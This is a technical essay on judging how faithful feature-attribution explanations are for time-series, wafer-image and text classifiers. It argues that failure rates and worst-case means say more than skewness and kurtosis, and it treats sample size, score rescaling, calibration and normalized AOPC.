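Kurtosis is also hard to estimate. Vidmar and Vratanar drew 100,000 random samples of each of three sizes from five known distributions and compared the estimates with the true values. For a strongly skewed distribution, most of the estimates were far off even with 1,000 observations per sample. In a separate test with samples of 100, the usual 95% confidence interval for that distribution's kurtosis missed the true value every time. They conclude that a reliable estimate requires thousands of observations, especially when extreme values are likely.

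Score drops with rare failures have this kind of distribution. If the all-or-nothing method is tested on 100 inputs, it will usually fail on one to six of them. One failure gives an excess kurtosis of 95, and six give 11.7, although the method is the same. Of the 20 public datasets that Wei and colleagues used, 11 contain fewer than 1,300 series, including the training data.

### Simpler summaries

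Four ordinary statistics come closer to what the clinician wants to know:

- The standard deviation measures how far the score drops typically lie from their mean.
- A low quantile, such as the 10% quantile, is the value that the worst 10% of inputs do not exceed.
- The failure rate is the share of inputs whose score drop is below a stated threshold.
- The mean of the worst 10% shows how bad the results are in that group.

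Suppose a method produces these twenty score drops at one level of corruption, sorted from lowest to highest:

0.00, 0.05, 0.30, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.75, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.85, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95

For comparison, suppose a steadier method gives 0.65 on ten inputs and 0.75 on the other ten. The two methods have the same mean.

| Summary | Twenty drops above | Steadier method |
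|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Standard deviation | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 10% quantile | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Failure rate (drop below 0.2) | 10% | 0% |
| Mean of the worst 10% | 0.025 | 0.65 |
| Skewness | −1.48 | 0 |
| Excess kurtosis | 1.14 | −2 |

The steadier method does better on all four simple summaries but worse on skewness and kurtosis. The other method's excess kurtosis is −2, the lowest possible value. The difference in means that complicated the earlier comparison does not affect this one.

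The standard deviation does not distinguish unusually good results from unusually bad ones, and a quantile does not reflect how bad the results beyond it are. If the lowest of the twenty drops were −0.5 instead of 0, the 10% quantile would still be 0.05, while the mean of the worst 10% would fall to −0.225.

The failure rate is the easiest measure to explain to a clinician, but it depends on the threshold. For the twenty drops, it is 10% with a threshold of 0.2, 15% with 0.5 and 20% with 0.6. Researchers should set the threshold before they see the results. One sensible choice is the score drop that a random ranking produces on the same input.

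All of these summaries also depend on the level of corruption. Researchers can avoid choosing one level by computing the area under each input's curve and summarising the areas.

The most useful additions to an average score are probably the failure rate, which shows how often the method fails, and the mean score on the worst 10% of inputs, which shows how badly it fails.

### Spread in published results

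Some recent papers report the spread alongside the mean. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested explanations for classifiers of defect patterns on silicon wafers. They scored the explanations by deletion area, where lower is better. For the convolutional network DenseNet-121 with Grad-CAM, the mean area over 594 results was 0.525 and the standard deviation was 0.286.

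Misclassified wafers do not explain this spread, because the standard deviation for DenseNet-121 was still 0.273, with a mean of 0.554, on the 140 wafers that all four tested networks classified correctly.

Jia and colleagues also give a 95% confidence interval for the mean of the 594 results, from 0.503 to 0.548. This interval describes how precisely they know the mean. It narrows as they test more wafers, so a narrow interval does not show that the results are consistent across wafers. The standard deviation measures how much the results vary between wafers, and more testing does not make it smaller.

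The mean area varied by defect type, from 0.151 for wafers that were almost entirely defective to 0.873 for wafers without a defect pattern. Jia and colleagues tested equal numbers of each of the nine types, so one can calculate from their figures that differences between types account for about 59% of the variance. An engineer who knows the predicted type can therefore learn more from the mean for that type than from the overall mean.

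These differences may not reflect the quality of the maps. In one of the three training runs, Grad-CAM's mean area for DenseNet-121 was 0.544, slightly worse than the 0.508 of a random ranking. If the maps were no better than chance on average, much of the spread probably comes from the wafers, since some keep their predicted class longer than others regardless of the order of removal.

Quartiles are another common way to show spread. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) compare a new variant of Integrated Gradients with five other methods on six image classifiers. For each method, they plot the mean, the interquartile range (the range of the middle half of the images) and the full range. The interquartile ranges of the new variant and its strongest competitor overlap substantially in both deletion and insertion tests.

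Such a plot is compact, but it does not show the failure rate. The low end of the full range depends only on the worst image, and the low end of the middle half shows only that a quarter of the images did worse. A method that fails on 2% of images and one that fails on 20% could have identical plots. The overlap between two methods' ranges also does not show which method does better on a given image, because the plot does not pair their results by image.

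### How many inputs does a failure rate need?

Twenty inputs are far too few to estimate a failure rate well. With two failures in twenty, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%.

Finding no failures at all does not mean that the rate is zero. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the limit for small drug trials in which no patient has a particular side effect, and the same calculation applies to attribution maps. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

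upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a test on 300 inputs finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, since the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound is 0.99%. For n inputs with no failures, this bound is approximately 3 divided by n.

| Inputs tested, with no failures | Upper 95% limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |

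Carter and Woolson also solve the formula for sample size, to plan a study. To show with 95% confidence that a method fails on fewer than 2% of inputs, a researcher must test at least 149 inputs and find no failures. The number rises to 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. One failure in 299 inputs raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%, which is too high to support the 1% claim.

If failures occur, the aim is usually to estimate their rate rather than to rule out a high one. Estimating a rate near 3% to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 inputs. Wei and colleagues' artificial dataset has 1,500 test series, which is enough, but many of their public datasets are too small.

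These numbers assume that the inputs are independent. Suppose 300 electrocardiograms come from 30 patients, and a map that fails on one of a patient's recordings fails on all of them. The study then has 30 independent observations, and finding no failures shows only that the failure rate is below 9.5%. Jia and colleagues have a related problem because their 594 results come from three trained copies of each network. They warn that their confidence intervals describe the tested wafers, not the variation between newly trained networks.

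The tested inputs must also resemble those the method will be used on. Wafers without a defect pattern make up about 85% of the labelled wafers in the full dataset, but only a ninth of those that Jia and colleagues tested. They are also the type with the worst result for DenseNet-121. If the test had kept the full dataset's proportions, the mean area would have been at least 0.76 instead of 0.525, even if every other type had matched the best one.

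## Does consistency across inputs follow the average score?

If the methods with the highest average faithfulness are also the most consistent across inputs, researchers can choose a method by its average and skip the analysis of individual inputs. Wei and colleagues compared six methods on 21 datasets and concluded that methods with higher average faithfulness are generally also more consistent, with some exceptions.

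Consistency and average score are partly linked by definition, because a method that works on nearly every input necessarily has a high average. The experiments don't settle whether methods with higher averages are also more consistent than their averages alone would imply, mainly because the skewness score depends heavily on the average.

### The experiments

The most detailed results come from the artificial dataset, in which each series has four channels of 500 steps. Wei and colleagues trained a convolutional network (CNN), a transformer and a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), which reads the series step by step in both directions. They explained the predictions with Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP, KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling, and ran each experiment five times.

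The transformer classified 92% of the 1,500 test series correctly. DeepSHAP ranked first and KernelSHAP last on both average faithfulness and consistency. Shapley value sampling and DeepLIFT nearly matched DeepSHAP on average faithfulness but were far behind it on skewness and kurtosis. Wei and colleagues note that, in the ridge-line plots, the score drops of these two methods move towards 1 only at higher levels of corruption.

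DeepSHAP's lead may be specific to this version of the task. Turbé and colleagues had used a similar artificial dataset with six channels, some of which contained distracting square waves. For their transformer, DeepSHAP had an area of 0.800, below Shapley value sampling and GradientSHAP (both 0.943) and Integrated Gradients (0.929).

Wei and colleagues then added random noise to their dataset at signal-to-noise ratios of 20, 15 and 10 decibels, so the signal had 100, about 32 and 10 times the power of the noise. They trained new networks on each noisy version with the same settings as before. The table gives the mean results over the original dataset and the three noisy versions, rescaled to a range of 0 to 1 across the six methods. It lists the methods within each network from lowest to highest average faithfulness.

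| Network | Method | Average (area) | Average (F1) | Skewness score | Kurtosis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| CNN | DeepLIFT | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| CNN | Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| CNN | GradientSHAP | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| CNN | DeepSHAP | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| CNN | Shapley value sampling | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
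| BiLSTM | KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| BiLSTM | DeepLIFT | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| BiLSTM | DeepSHAP | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| BiLSTM | GradientSHAP | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| BiLSTM | Integrated Gradients | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| BiLSTM | Shapley value sampling | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Transformer | KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Transformer | GradientSHAP | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
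| Transformer | Integrated Gradients | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Transformer | DeepLIFT | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Transformer | DeepSHAP | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Transformer | Shapley value sampling | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

Shapley value sampling has the largest area and the best skewness score for all three networks, and Wei and colleagues call it the most robust method under noise. DeepSHAP's results for the transformer varied a lot between the four versions of the dataset, with standard deviations of 0.25 for the area, 0.33 for skewness and 0.42 for kurtosis. Because Wei and colleagues report only means and standard deviations over the four versions, it is unclear whether noise strengthens or weakens the link between the average score and consistency across inputs.

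The 20 public datasets are more varied, with 361 to 16,637 series, 8 to 1,024 time steps, 1 to 30 channels and 2 to 10 classes. One consists of electrocardiograms, and the others come from the UCR archive, a standard collection of time series. DeepSHAP did best on both average faithfulness and consistency for the CNN, and Shapley value sampling did best on both for the other two networks. KernelSHAP had the lowest average faithfulness on every dataset with every network. For the BiLSTM and the transformer, the scores of the other four methods varied widely between datasets, so Wei and colleagues conclude that these methods succeed on some datasets and fail on others.

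### How well the rankings match

Wei and colleagues do not report a correlation between the scores, but one can calculate it from the table. The rank correlation is 1 if two scores put the six methods in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

| Network | Area and skewness score | Area and kurtosis score | Area and kurtosis score, without KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
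| CNN | 0.90 | −0.06 | 0.67 |
| BiLSTM | 1.00 | −0.09 | 0.60 |
| Transformer | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.90 |

The skewness score ranks the methods almost exactly as the area does. When F1 replaces the area, the correlations are 0.89, 1.00 and 0.94. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, since two random orders of six methods have only a 1 in 720 chance of matching exactly.

Six methods are still a small sample, and they are not independent. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT scores, GradientSHAP extends Integrated Gradients, and four of the six approximate Shapley values. Some ranks also depend on tiny differences. For the CNN, the areas of DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP differ by at most 0.01, while their standard deviations are between 0.06 and 0.11.

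Kurtosis, unlike skewness, has almost no correlation with the area for two of the networks and a weak one for the third when all six methods are included. Removing KernelSHAP makes all three correlations clearly positive. From the formulas for skewness and kurtosis alone, one would expect both the close match with skewness and the effect of KernelSHAP.

### Why skewness follows the average

The simplest case is a method whose score drop is always either 1 or 0. Let p be the share of inputs with a drop of 1. The mean drop is then also p. The averages of the second, third and fourth powers of the differences from the mean are

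m₂ = p(1 − p)

m₃ = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

m₄ = p(1 − p)(1 − 3p(1 − p))

Inserting these into the definitions of skewness and excess kurtosis gives

skewness = (1 − 2p) / √(p(1 − p))

excess kurtosis = 1 / (p(1 − p)) − 6

| Share of inputs with a drop of 1 (p) | Mean | Standard deviation | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 4.13 | 15.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −2 |
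| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.22 | −4.13 | 15.05 |

Skewness falls steadily as p rises, from positive when most inputs have a drop of 0 to negative when most have a drop of 1. Wei and colleagues treat more negative skewness as a sign of greater robustness, so the method with the higher mean always gets the better skewness at a given level of corruption.

One can even calculate the mean from the skewness:

p = ½ × (1 − skewness / √(skewness² + 4))

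Wei and colleagues' example of a robust distribution has a skewness of −6.00. If the drops were all 0 or 1, that skewness would show only that their mean, p, was 0.974.

Some deletion tests produce only zeros and ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives an explanation a comprehensiveness score of 1 if deleting the k most important parts of a text changes the model's prediction, and 0 if it does not. For a given k, the mean score is the share of texts whose prediction changes. This mean determines the standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis, so they add no information.

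The paper also averages each text's results over many values of k. For example, a text whose prediction changes at 12 of 20 values gets 0.6. Because these averages can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their spread across texts can contain information that the overall mean does not.

### Score drops between 0 and 1

Most of the drops in Wei and colleagues' test are neither exactly 0 nor exactly 1, but a similar relationship between mean and skewness holds for many distributions of intermediate values. Pellett and Valbuena (2025), in *Disentangling dispersion from mean reveals true heterogeneity-diversity relationships*, examine measures of spread for variables that have a lower or upper limit. When the mean is close to a limit, the values have little room to vary, so the usual measures of spread change with the mean. To correct for this, they divide the variance by the mean's distances from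 the lower limit L and the upper limit U:

δ = variance / ((mean − L) × (U − mean))

For drops between 0 and 1, the denominator is the largest possible variance given their mean, so δ is 1 if every drop is 0 or 1, and 0 if all inputs have the same drop.

Pellett and Valbuena prove that δ does not depend on the mean for variables with a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between two limits that includes single humps and peaks at both ends. The standard formulas for this family give the skewness in terms of δ and the mean μ:

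skewness = (2√δ / (1 + δ)) × (1 − 2μ) / √(μ(1 − μ))

The second factor is the formula for the two-valued case, with μ in place of p, so for any fixed δ, skewness falls as the mean rises. If three methods all had a δ of 0.1 and their means were 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, their skewness would be 0, −0.86 and −2.37. The third method would rank as the most consistent by skewness score, although each method has the same spread relative to the largest spread possible at its mean.

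This relationship does not hold for every distribution. Drops spread evenly over a narrow range have a skewness of 0 whatever their mean, and removing a method's rare failures can raise its mean but worsen its skewness. The correlations of 0.90 to 1.00 were therefore not inevitable, but we would expect them if the methods differed in consistency only as much as their means imply. They are thus little evidence of any further link between consistency and average score.

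Pellett and Valbuena show that this kind of dependence has misled ecologists. An earlier study of breeding birds in Catalonia had found that the number of species first rises and then falls as elevation becomes more varied, and ecologists had developed a theory to explain the fall. But the number of species also depends on the mean elevation, and the usual measures of variation change with that mean. When Pellett and Valbuena used δ to reanalyse the data for 285 areas, the number of species rose with the variation in elevation and did not later fall.

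### Why KernelSHAP scores well on kurtosis

When the drops take only two values, their excess kurtosis is lowest at p = 0.5 and rises symmetrically as p approaches 0 or 1.

The results under noise have this U shape. For the BiLSTM, the kurtosis scores in order of increasing average faithfulness are 0.99, 0.04, 0.03, 0.00, 0.09 and 0.65. The least and most faithful methods on average have high scores, while the four in between are close to 0. The CNN and the transformer show a weaker form of the same pattern.

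KernelSHAP is at the low end because its rankings were hardly better than chance. Turbé and colleagues tested it on nine combinations of network and dataset, and it did better than a random ranking in five and worse in four. The difference in area was never more than 0.045. This is probably because KernelSHAP fits a regression with a coefficient for every point in the series, which needs a very large number of model runs when there are thousands of points.

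If a map is close to random, corrupting its highest-ranked points barely changes the score for most inputs. A few inputs still lose much of their score, by luck or because the model was uncertain about them. These outliers give the distribution of score drops a high kurtosis.

Wei and colleagues advise checking the average first, which would exclude KernelSHAP. But this also removes methods on the left side of the U, so kurtosis is more likely to rise with the average among the remaining methods. This may largely explain the positive correlations without KernelSHAP, which range from 0.60 to 0.90. For the CNN, the correlation of 0.67 also depends on kurtosis scores of 0.07, 0.08 and 0.09, whose standard deviations are about as large as the scores.

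### Scores that depend on the other methods

Wei and colleagues rescale every score across the six methods, so each method's score depends on which others are in the comparison. Turbé and colleagues report areas without rescaling for the CNN on their artificial dataset, and these show how large the effect can be.

| Method | Area | Rescaled across six methods | Rescaled without KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
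| Shapley value sampling | 0.757 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.717 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.673 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.659 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.626 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.335 | 0.00 | – |

DeepLIFT would fall from 0.69 to 0 without any change in its maps or in the network.

A rescaled area near 0 roughly means that a method does little better than chance, because KernelSHAP always comes last and is about as good as a random ranking. The kurtosis score has no such reference point. For the BiLSTM, GradientSHAP has a kurtosis score of 0 but a middling average.

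Rescaling does not change the order of the methods within a single experiment, so it would not affect a rank correlation for that experiment. But the results under noise are means of rescaled scores from four versions of the dataset. Rescaling gives a version in which five methods are nearly tied as much weight as one in which they differ widely, which can change the order of the means.

Comparisons between datasets are affected more, because the best method scores 1 on every dataset, however good it is. For Turbé and colleagues' CNN, the largest area was 0.757 on the artificial data and 0.465 on electrocardiograms, and both would become 1. Wei and colleagues' box plots therefore do not show which datasets had more faithful explanations overall.

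### Unequal amounts of corruption

The average and the consistency scores also measure corruption differently. The average uses the share of all time points corrupted, while Wei and colleagues calculate the areas for skewness and kurtosis over k, the percentage of positively scored points.

Suppose two methods rank the 2,000 points of a series (four channels of 500 steps) in the same order. One gives positive scores to the top 400 points and the other to the top 1,200. When k is 15%, the test corrupts 60 points for the first method and 180 for the second. The second method will usually show larger drops at that level and a more negative skewness, although both methods identified the important points equally well.

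This could explain the main exception that Wei and colleagues report. For the transformer on the data without noise, DeepSHAP was far ahead of Shapley value sampling on skewness and kurtosis but only slightly ahead on average faithfulness. The same pattern would appear if DeepSHAP gave positive scores to more points, because its drops would then move towards 1 at a lower k. Wei and colleagues do not report how many points each method scores positively, so their results cannot rule this out.

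The same problem affects the spread of scores within one method. If a method gives positive scores to 30% of the points in one series and 60% in another, the test corrupts twice as large a share of the second series at every level. Some of the difference between the two score drops then comes from the amount of corruption, even if the maps are equally good.

On very short inputs, the lowest levels of corruption can cover less than one value. Each input in PenDigits, one of the public datasets, has eight time steps and two channels, or 16 values. Even if all 16 have positive scores, 5% of them is only 0.8 of a value.

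### An independent test

A fairer test would compare failure rates between methods with the same mean score. A high mean limits how many inputs can fail, so we would expect methods with higher means to fail less often. If methods with equal means have different failure rates, the difference must come from something other than the mean.

Researchers can match the means by adjusting the level of corruption. For example, one method might reach a mean drop of 0.70 when the test corrupts 10% of the points, and another when it corrupts 15%. Their failure rates could still differ, as in the two sets of twenty drops compared earlier, which both had a mean of 0.70 but failure rates of 10% and 0%. If methods with higher average faithfulness regularly had lower failure rates after this matching, consistency would follow the average for a reason other than arithmetic. Because the matched tests corrupt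 different amounts of the input, researchers should also compare the methods at equal levels of corruption, to check that the result does not depend on how unnatural the inputs have become.

Another option is a measure of spread that corrects for the mean, such as δ. In *Sidelining the mean*, Mestdagh (2017) calculates the largest variance, standard deviation and distance between percentiles that bounded measurements can have for a given mean, so that researchers can express the observed variability relative to that maximum. If the limits are 0 and 1, δ is 0.36 for the first set of twenty drops and 0.01 for the second.

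Choosing the limits takes some care, because a score drop can be negative and its lowest possible value depends on the original probability. If the original probability is 0.6, the lowest possible drop is −0.67, and if it is 0.9, the lowest is −0.11. Pellett and Valbuena advise against using the smallest and largest values in a small sample as the limits. Researchers could instead apply δ to the class probability after corruption, which always lies between 0 and 1, although its spread also reflects differences in the original probabilities.

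δ is useful for testing the link but not for choosing a method. Because it removes the effect of the mean, it equals 1 both for a method that fails completely on 3% of inputs and succeeds fully on the rest, and for one that fails on 50%. A clinician would care a great deal about that difference.

Wei and colleagues' experiments could supply much of the data for such a test. The experiments cover 20 public datasets, three networks and six methods, which gives 360 distributions of score drops. Calculating means and failure rates from these requires no new model runs. Corrupting the same number of points for every method would require repeating the deletion test, but not retraining the networks. The failure rates would be imprecise for the smaller datasets.

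### Methods, datasets and inputs

Consistency could follow the average score across methods or across datasets. Comparing methods on the same dataset and network shows whether the method with the highest average also has the fewest failures. Comparing datasets for a single method shows whether it fails less often where its average is higher. The correlations calculated from the results under noise are across methods only. Pooling all 360 combinations into one correlation would mix the two comparisons, so large differences between datasets could hide a relationship across methods or make one appear where there is none.

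*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports an average score and a failure rate for SHAP and LIME on two datasets. Both are averaged over test inputs and over a Rashomon set, a group of different models that fit the same data about equally well. The average score is a rank correlation, which is about 0 for random attributions. The failure rate is the share of cases that fail a yes-or-no faithfulness check.

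| Dataset | Method | Average score | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | SHAP | 0.626 | 6% |
| California Housing | LIME | 0.711 | 6% |
| Wine Quality | SHAP | 0.290 | 26% |
| Wine Quality | LIME | 0.313 | 20% |

For both methods, the average is much lower and the failure rate much higher on Wine Quality, so the two measures agree across datasets. They agree less well across methods, because LIME has the higher average on both datasets but fewer failures only on Wine Quality. On California Housing, choosing LIME for its higher average would not have reduced the failure rate, at least to the nearest percentage point. Two datasets and two methods are far too few for a general conclusion, and the means are not matched. But the example shows that an average can predict which dataset will be difficult without predicting which method will fail less often.

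Consistency across inputs has no meaning for a single input, because there is only one result. Faithfulness measures can still be compared on that input by how they rank two maps, and Shanklin and colleagues point out that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair differently. Two measures can therefore rank the methods identically on average but rank their maps for one patient's electrocardiogram differently.

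## Does a small score drop mean that the explanation is bad?

A small score drop can mean that the attribution map is wrong. But the prediction may also be hard to disturb whichever part of the input one corrupts first, or the random replacement values may happen to leave it intact. A failure rate counts every small drop as a failure of the map.

A small score drop can occur because the attribution map is wrong or because the prediction is hard to disturb. A clinician with one electrocardiogram needs to know which, because a wrong map is worthless, but if the prediction is hard to disturb, the map may be correct and the prediction well supported.

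### Predictions that are hard to disturb

Many classifiers sum the evidence for a class into an unbounded number, the logit, and then convert it into a probability. With two classes, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)), and the classifier switches from one class to the other at a logit of 0, the decision boundary. Suppose a correct map ranks one heartbeat first in each of two recordings, and corrupting this heartbeat lowers the logit by 5 in both.

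| Recording | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after | Score drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the boundary | 2 | 0.881 | −3 | 0.047 | 0.95 |
| Far from the boundary | 10 | 0.99995 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

The maps are equally good and the loss of evidence is the same, but one score drop is over 100 times the other. The recording with a logit of 10 can lose 5 and the model will still assign it to the same class. Its probability is also saturated, meaning it is so close to 1 that the loss hardly changes it. Measuring the plain fall in the logit avoids this, and Shanklin and colleagues allow either the probability or the logit as the model's score. But logits have no common scale across models, so a threshold for failure is harder to set.

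Redundant evidence can keep a classifier's score high even without saturation. Suppose a classifier reports a disease if at least one of ten heartbeats is abnormal, and all ten are abnormal. A correct attribution map gives the ten heartbeats equal weight. Corrupting any nine of them leaves the classifier's score unchanged, and it falls only when the tenth is corrupted too.

Some predictions depend on the absence of something. In the wafer tests by Jia and colleagues, a small vision transformer had a mean deletion area (lower is better) of 0.073 on wafers with a defect in the centre, but 0.593 with the same attribution method on wafers without a defect pattern. The other three networks had areas between 0.61 and 0.87 on the wafers without a pattern. A likely reason is that these wafers have no defect that blanking out pixels could remove.

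The replacement value can also count as evidence for the predicted class. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, ran deletion tests on four time-series datasets with two types of network. The tests worked well for some classes and much less well for others, and the replacements that worked best on average often produced the largest differences between classes. Baer and colleagues suspect that a network learns to associate a value such as zero with one class. Replacing important points with zeros would then strengthen a prediction of that class, even if the map is correct. They also cite Schlegel and colleagues, who tested 16 kinds of replacement and found that, on most datasets, none of them changed the predicted class for more than about 60% of inputs.

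If a network with two classes has no evidence left and gives each class a probability of 0.5, the score drops by at most 0.5. A drop near 1 means that the corrupted input looks like the other class to the network. This could affect the artificial task of Wei and colleagues, because random noise varies quickly from step to step and an untreated network might respond to it as it would to fast oscillation. Drops would then be large for series whose frequencies add up to less than 60 and small for the others, regardless of the map. Wei and colleagues do not report the drops by class, so one can't tell whether this happened.

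Replacing pixels may also fail to remove the evidence in them. When Jia and colleagues blurred the highest-ranked pixels instead of setting them to zero, the mean deletion area for the vision transformer rose from 0.221 to 0.693, even though the network and attribution method were the same. They suggest that blurring a compact defect leaves enough of it for the classifier to recognize.

### The calibration experiment

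Wei and colleagues ran one experiment to find out whether distance from the decision boundary affects their comparison of methods. In the artificial dataset, they know this distance for every series. The two frequencies add up to between 20 and 100, and the boundary is at 60. They rescale the sum to a number between 0 and 1:

f = (sum − 20) / 80

They then retrain the transformer with an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

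loss = cross-entropy + mean squared error between P(class 0) and 1 − f

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. A series belongs to class 0 if its sum is below 60. A series with a sum of 40 has an f of 0.25, so the extra term pulls its probability of class 0 towards 0.75. At the boundary, the target is 0.5. The aim is for the network's confidence to reflect the distance from the boundary.

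Wei and colleagues trained another network with the corresponding term for class 1. For both networks, the distribution of score drops was more left-skewed and more sharply peaked than for the original network. They conclude that calibration makes attribution methods more robust but doesn't change how the methods perform relative to each other. They infer that their framework ranks methods correctly regardless of how sensitive the inputs are.

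The loss may not have had the intended effect. For a series with a sum of 40, a probability of 0.75 gives a cross-entropy of 0.29 and a squared error of 0, for a total of 0.29. A probability of 1 gives a cross-entropy of 0 and a squared error of 0.06, for a lower total of 0.06. With the equal weights printed in the paper, the loss is lowest at a probability of 1 for every series, so the squared error only reduces how strongly the loss favours full confidence near the boundary. Wei and colleagues do not report the retrained networks' probabilities, so it is unclear how far confidence fell.

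The two networks also effectively repeat the same experiment, because the squared errors for class 0 and class 1 are equal if the two class probabilities add up to 1, as they normally do.

The only evidence that the ranking of methods stayed the same is a set of ridge-line plots, with no table of average, skewness and kurtosis scores for the retrained networks. The plots show that KernelSHAP is still much worse than the others. But on the original network, Shapley value sampling and DeepLIFT had nearly the same average score as DeepSHAP, so a change in their order would be hard to see. The experiment also used only one artificial task and one type of network, which is a narrow basis for a general claim about sensitivity. Nobody can repeat it directly on electrocardiograms, because it requires knowing each recording's true distance from the boundary.

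Even if the ranking is stable, it does not show what a small drop means for one input. In the experiment, the distributions changed although the attribution methods did not, so a failure rate depends on the network as well as the method. The retrained network may also have learned to rely more on the inserted oscillations, since the extra term contains information about their frequencies. The larger drops would then reflect a change in what the network uses as well as in its confidence.

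In the usual sense, a classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. In the artificial task, the frequencies determine the class completely, so a classifier that always gets series with a sum of 40 right should be certain about them. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) find that common classifiers for images and tables are badly calibrated in this sense on corrupted inputs, and they show that correcting the probabilities of intact inputs is not enough. To fix this, they divide the logits by a number called the temperature, which they fit separately for each level of corruption.

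In the electrocardiogram example, if the temperature is 4 both before and after corruption, the logits of the confident recording become 2.5 and 1.25. Its probability then falls from 0.924 to 0.777, and the score drop is 0.16 instead of 0.007. The predicted class and the map stay the same. Decker and colleagues stress that calibration is a property of groups of predictions, so the clinician can't check it on a single recording.

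### The attainable range

Another approach is to find the best and worst scores that any map could get on the same input. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) do this for language models in *Normalized AOPC*. AOPC is the mean fall in output over a deletion test. Their version leaves out the step at which nothing has been deleted, so its values differ slightly from those of the earlier formula. They call the score comprehensiveness if the highest-ranked features are deleted first (higher is better) and sufficiency if the lowest-ranked are deleted first (lower is better).

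They show with two linear models that a perfect map does not guarantee a particular score. Each model has four features that are either on (1) or off (0):

model 1 = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

model 2 = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

With all features on, both models output 1, and the correct attribution scores are the coefficients. Switching off model 1's features from most to least important produces cumulative drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so its comprehensiveness, the average drop, is 0.75. For model 2, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and the comprehensiveness is 0.90. Model 2 also has better sufficiency, at 0.35 against 0.50. Its scores are better only because it relies on fewer features.

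The other two models contain interactions. In the OR model, a pair of features contributes if at least one of them is on. In the AND model, it contributes only if both are on:

OR model = 0.7 × (x₁ or x₂) + 0.3 × (x₃ or x₄)

AND model = 0.7 × (x₁ and x₂) + 0.3 × (x₃ and x₄)

In the OR model, the most damaging order removes x₁ and x₂ first. The falls are 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.60. The least damaging order removes one feature from each pair, then the other feature of the weaker pair. The falls are then 0, 0, 0.3 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.325. In the AND model, removing x₁ and then x₃ brings the output to 0, so the maximum mean fall is 0.925. Removing the weaker pair first gives the minimum, 0.65.

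| Model | Lowest AOPC of any order | Highest AOPC of any order |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Linear model 2 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| OR model | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| AND model | 0.65 | 0.925 |

These limits define the attainable range. The best possible map for the OR model scores lower than the worst possible map for the AND model.

Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each input's AOPC to its own attainable range:

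normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The worst order then scores 0 and the best scores 1. Equation 8 in the paper subtracts the highest value in the numerator instead of the lowest, which would put all scores between −1 and 0. The paper's algorithm correctly subtracts the lowest value.

The limits also varied a lot between real models. On short restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the highest attainable AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another. If the lowest attainable value is 0, an AOPC of 0.25 is close to the best possible for the first model (0.83 when rescaled to between 0 and 1) but poor for the second (0.31).

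The limits on the score drop also vary between inputs to the same model, which matters more for the clinician. If no order of the features could have produced a much larger drop, a small drop does not mean that the map failed.

### Finding the limits

The exact version of the method tries every order of the features. N features have N! orders, which is about 479 million for 12 features. Edin and colleagues used this version only for texts of up to 12 features.

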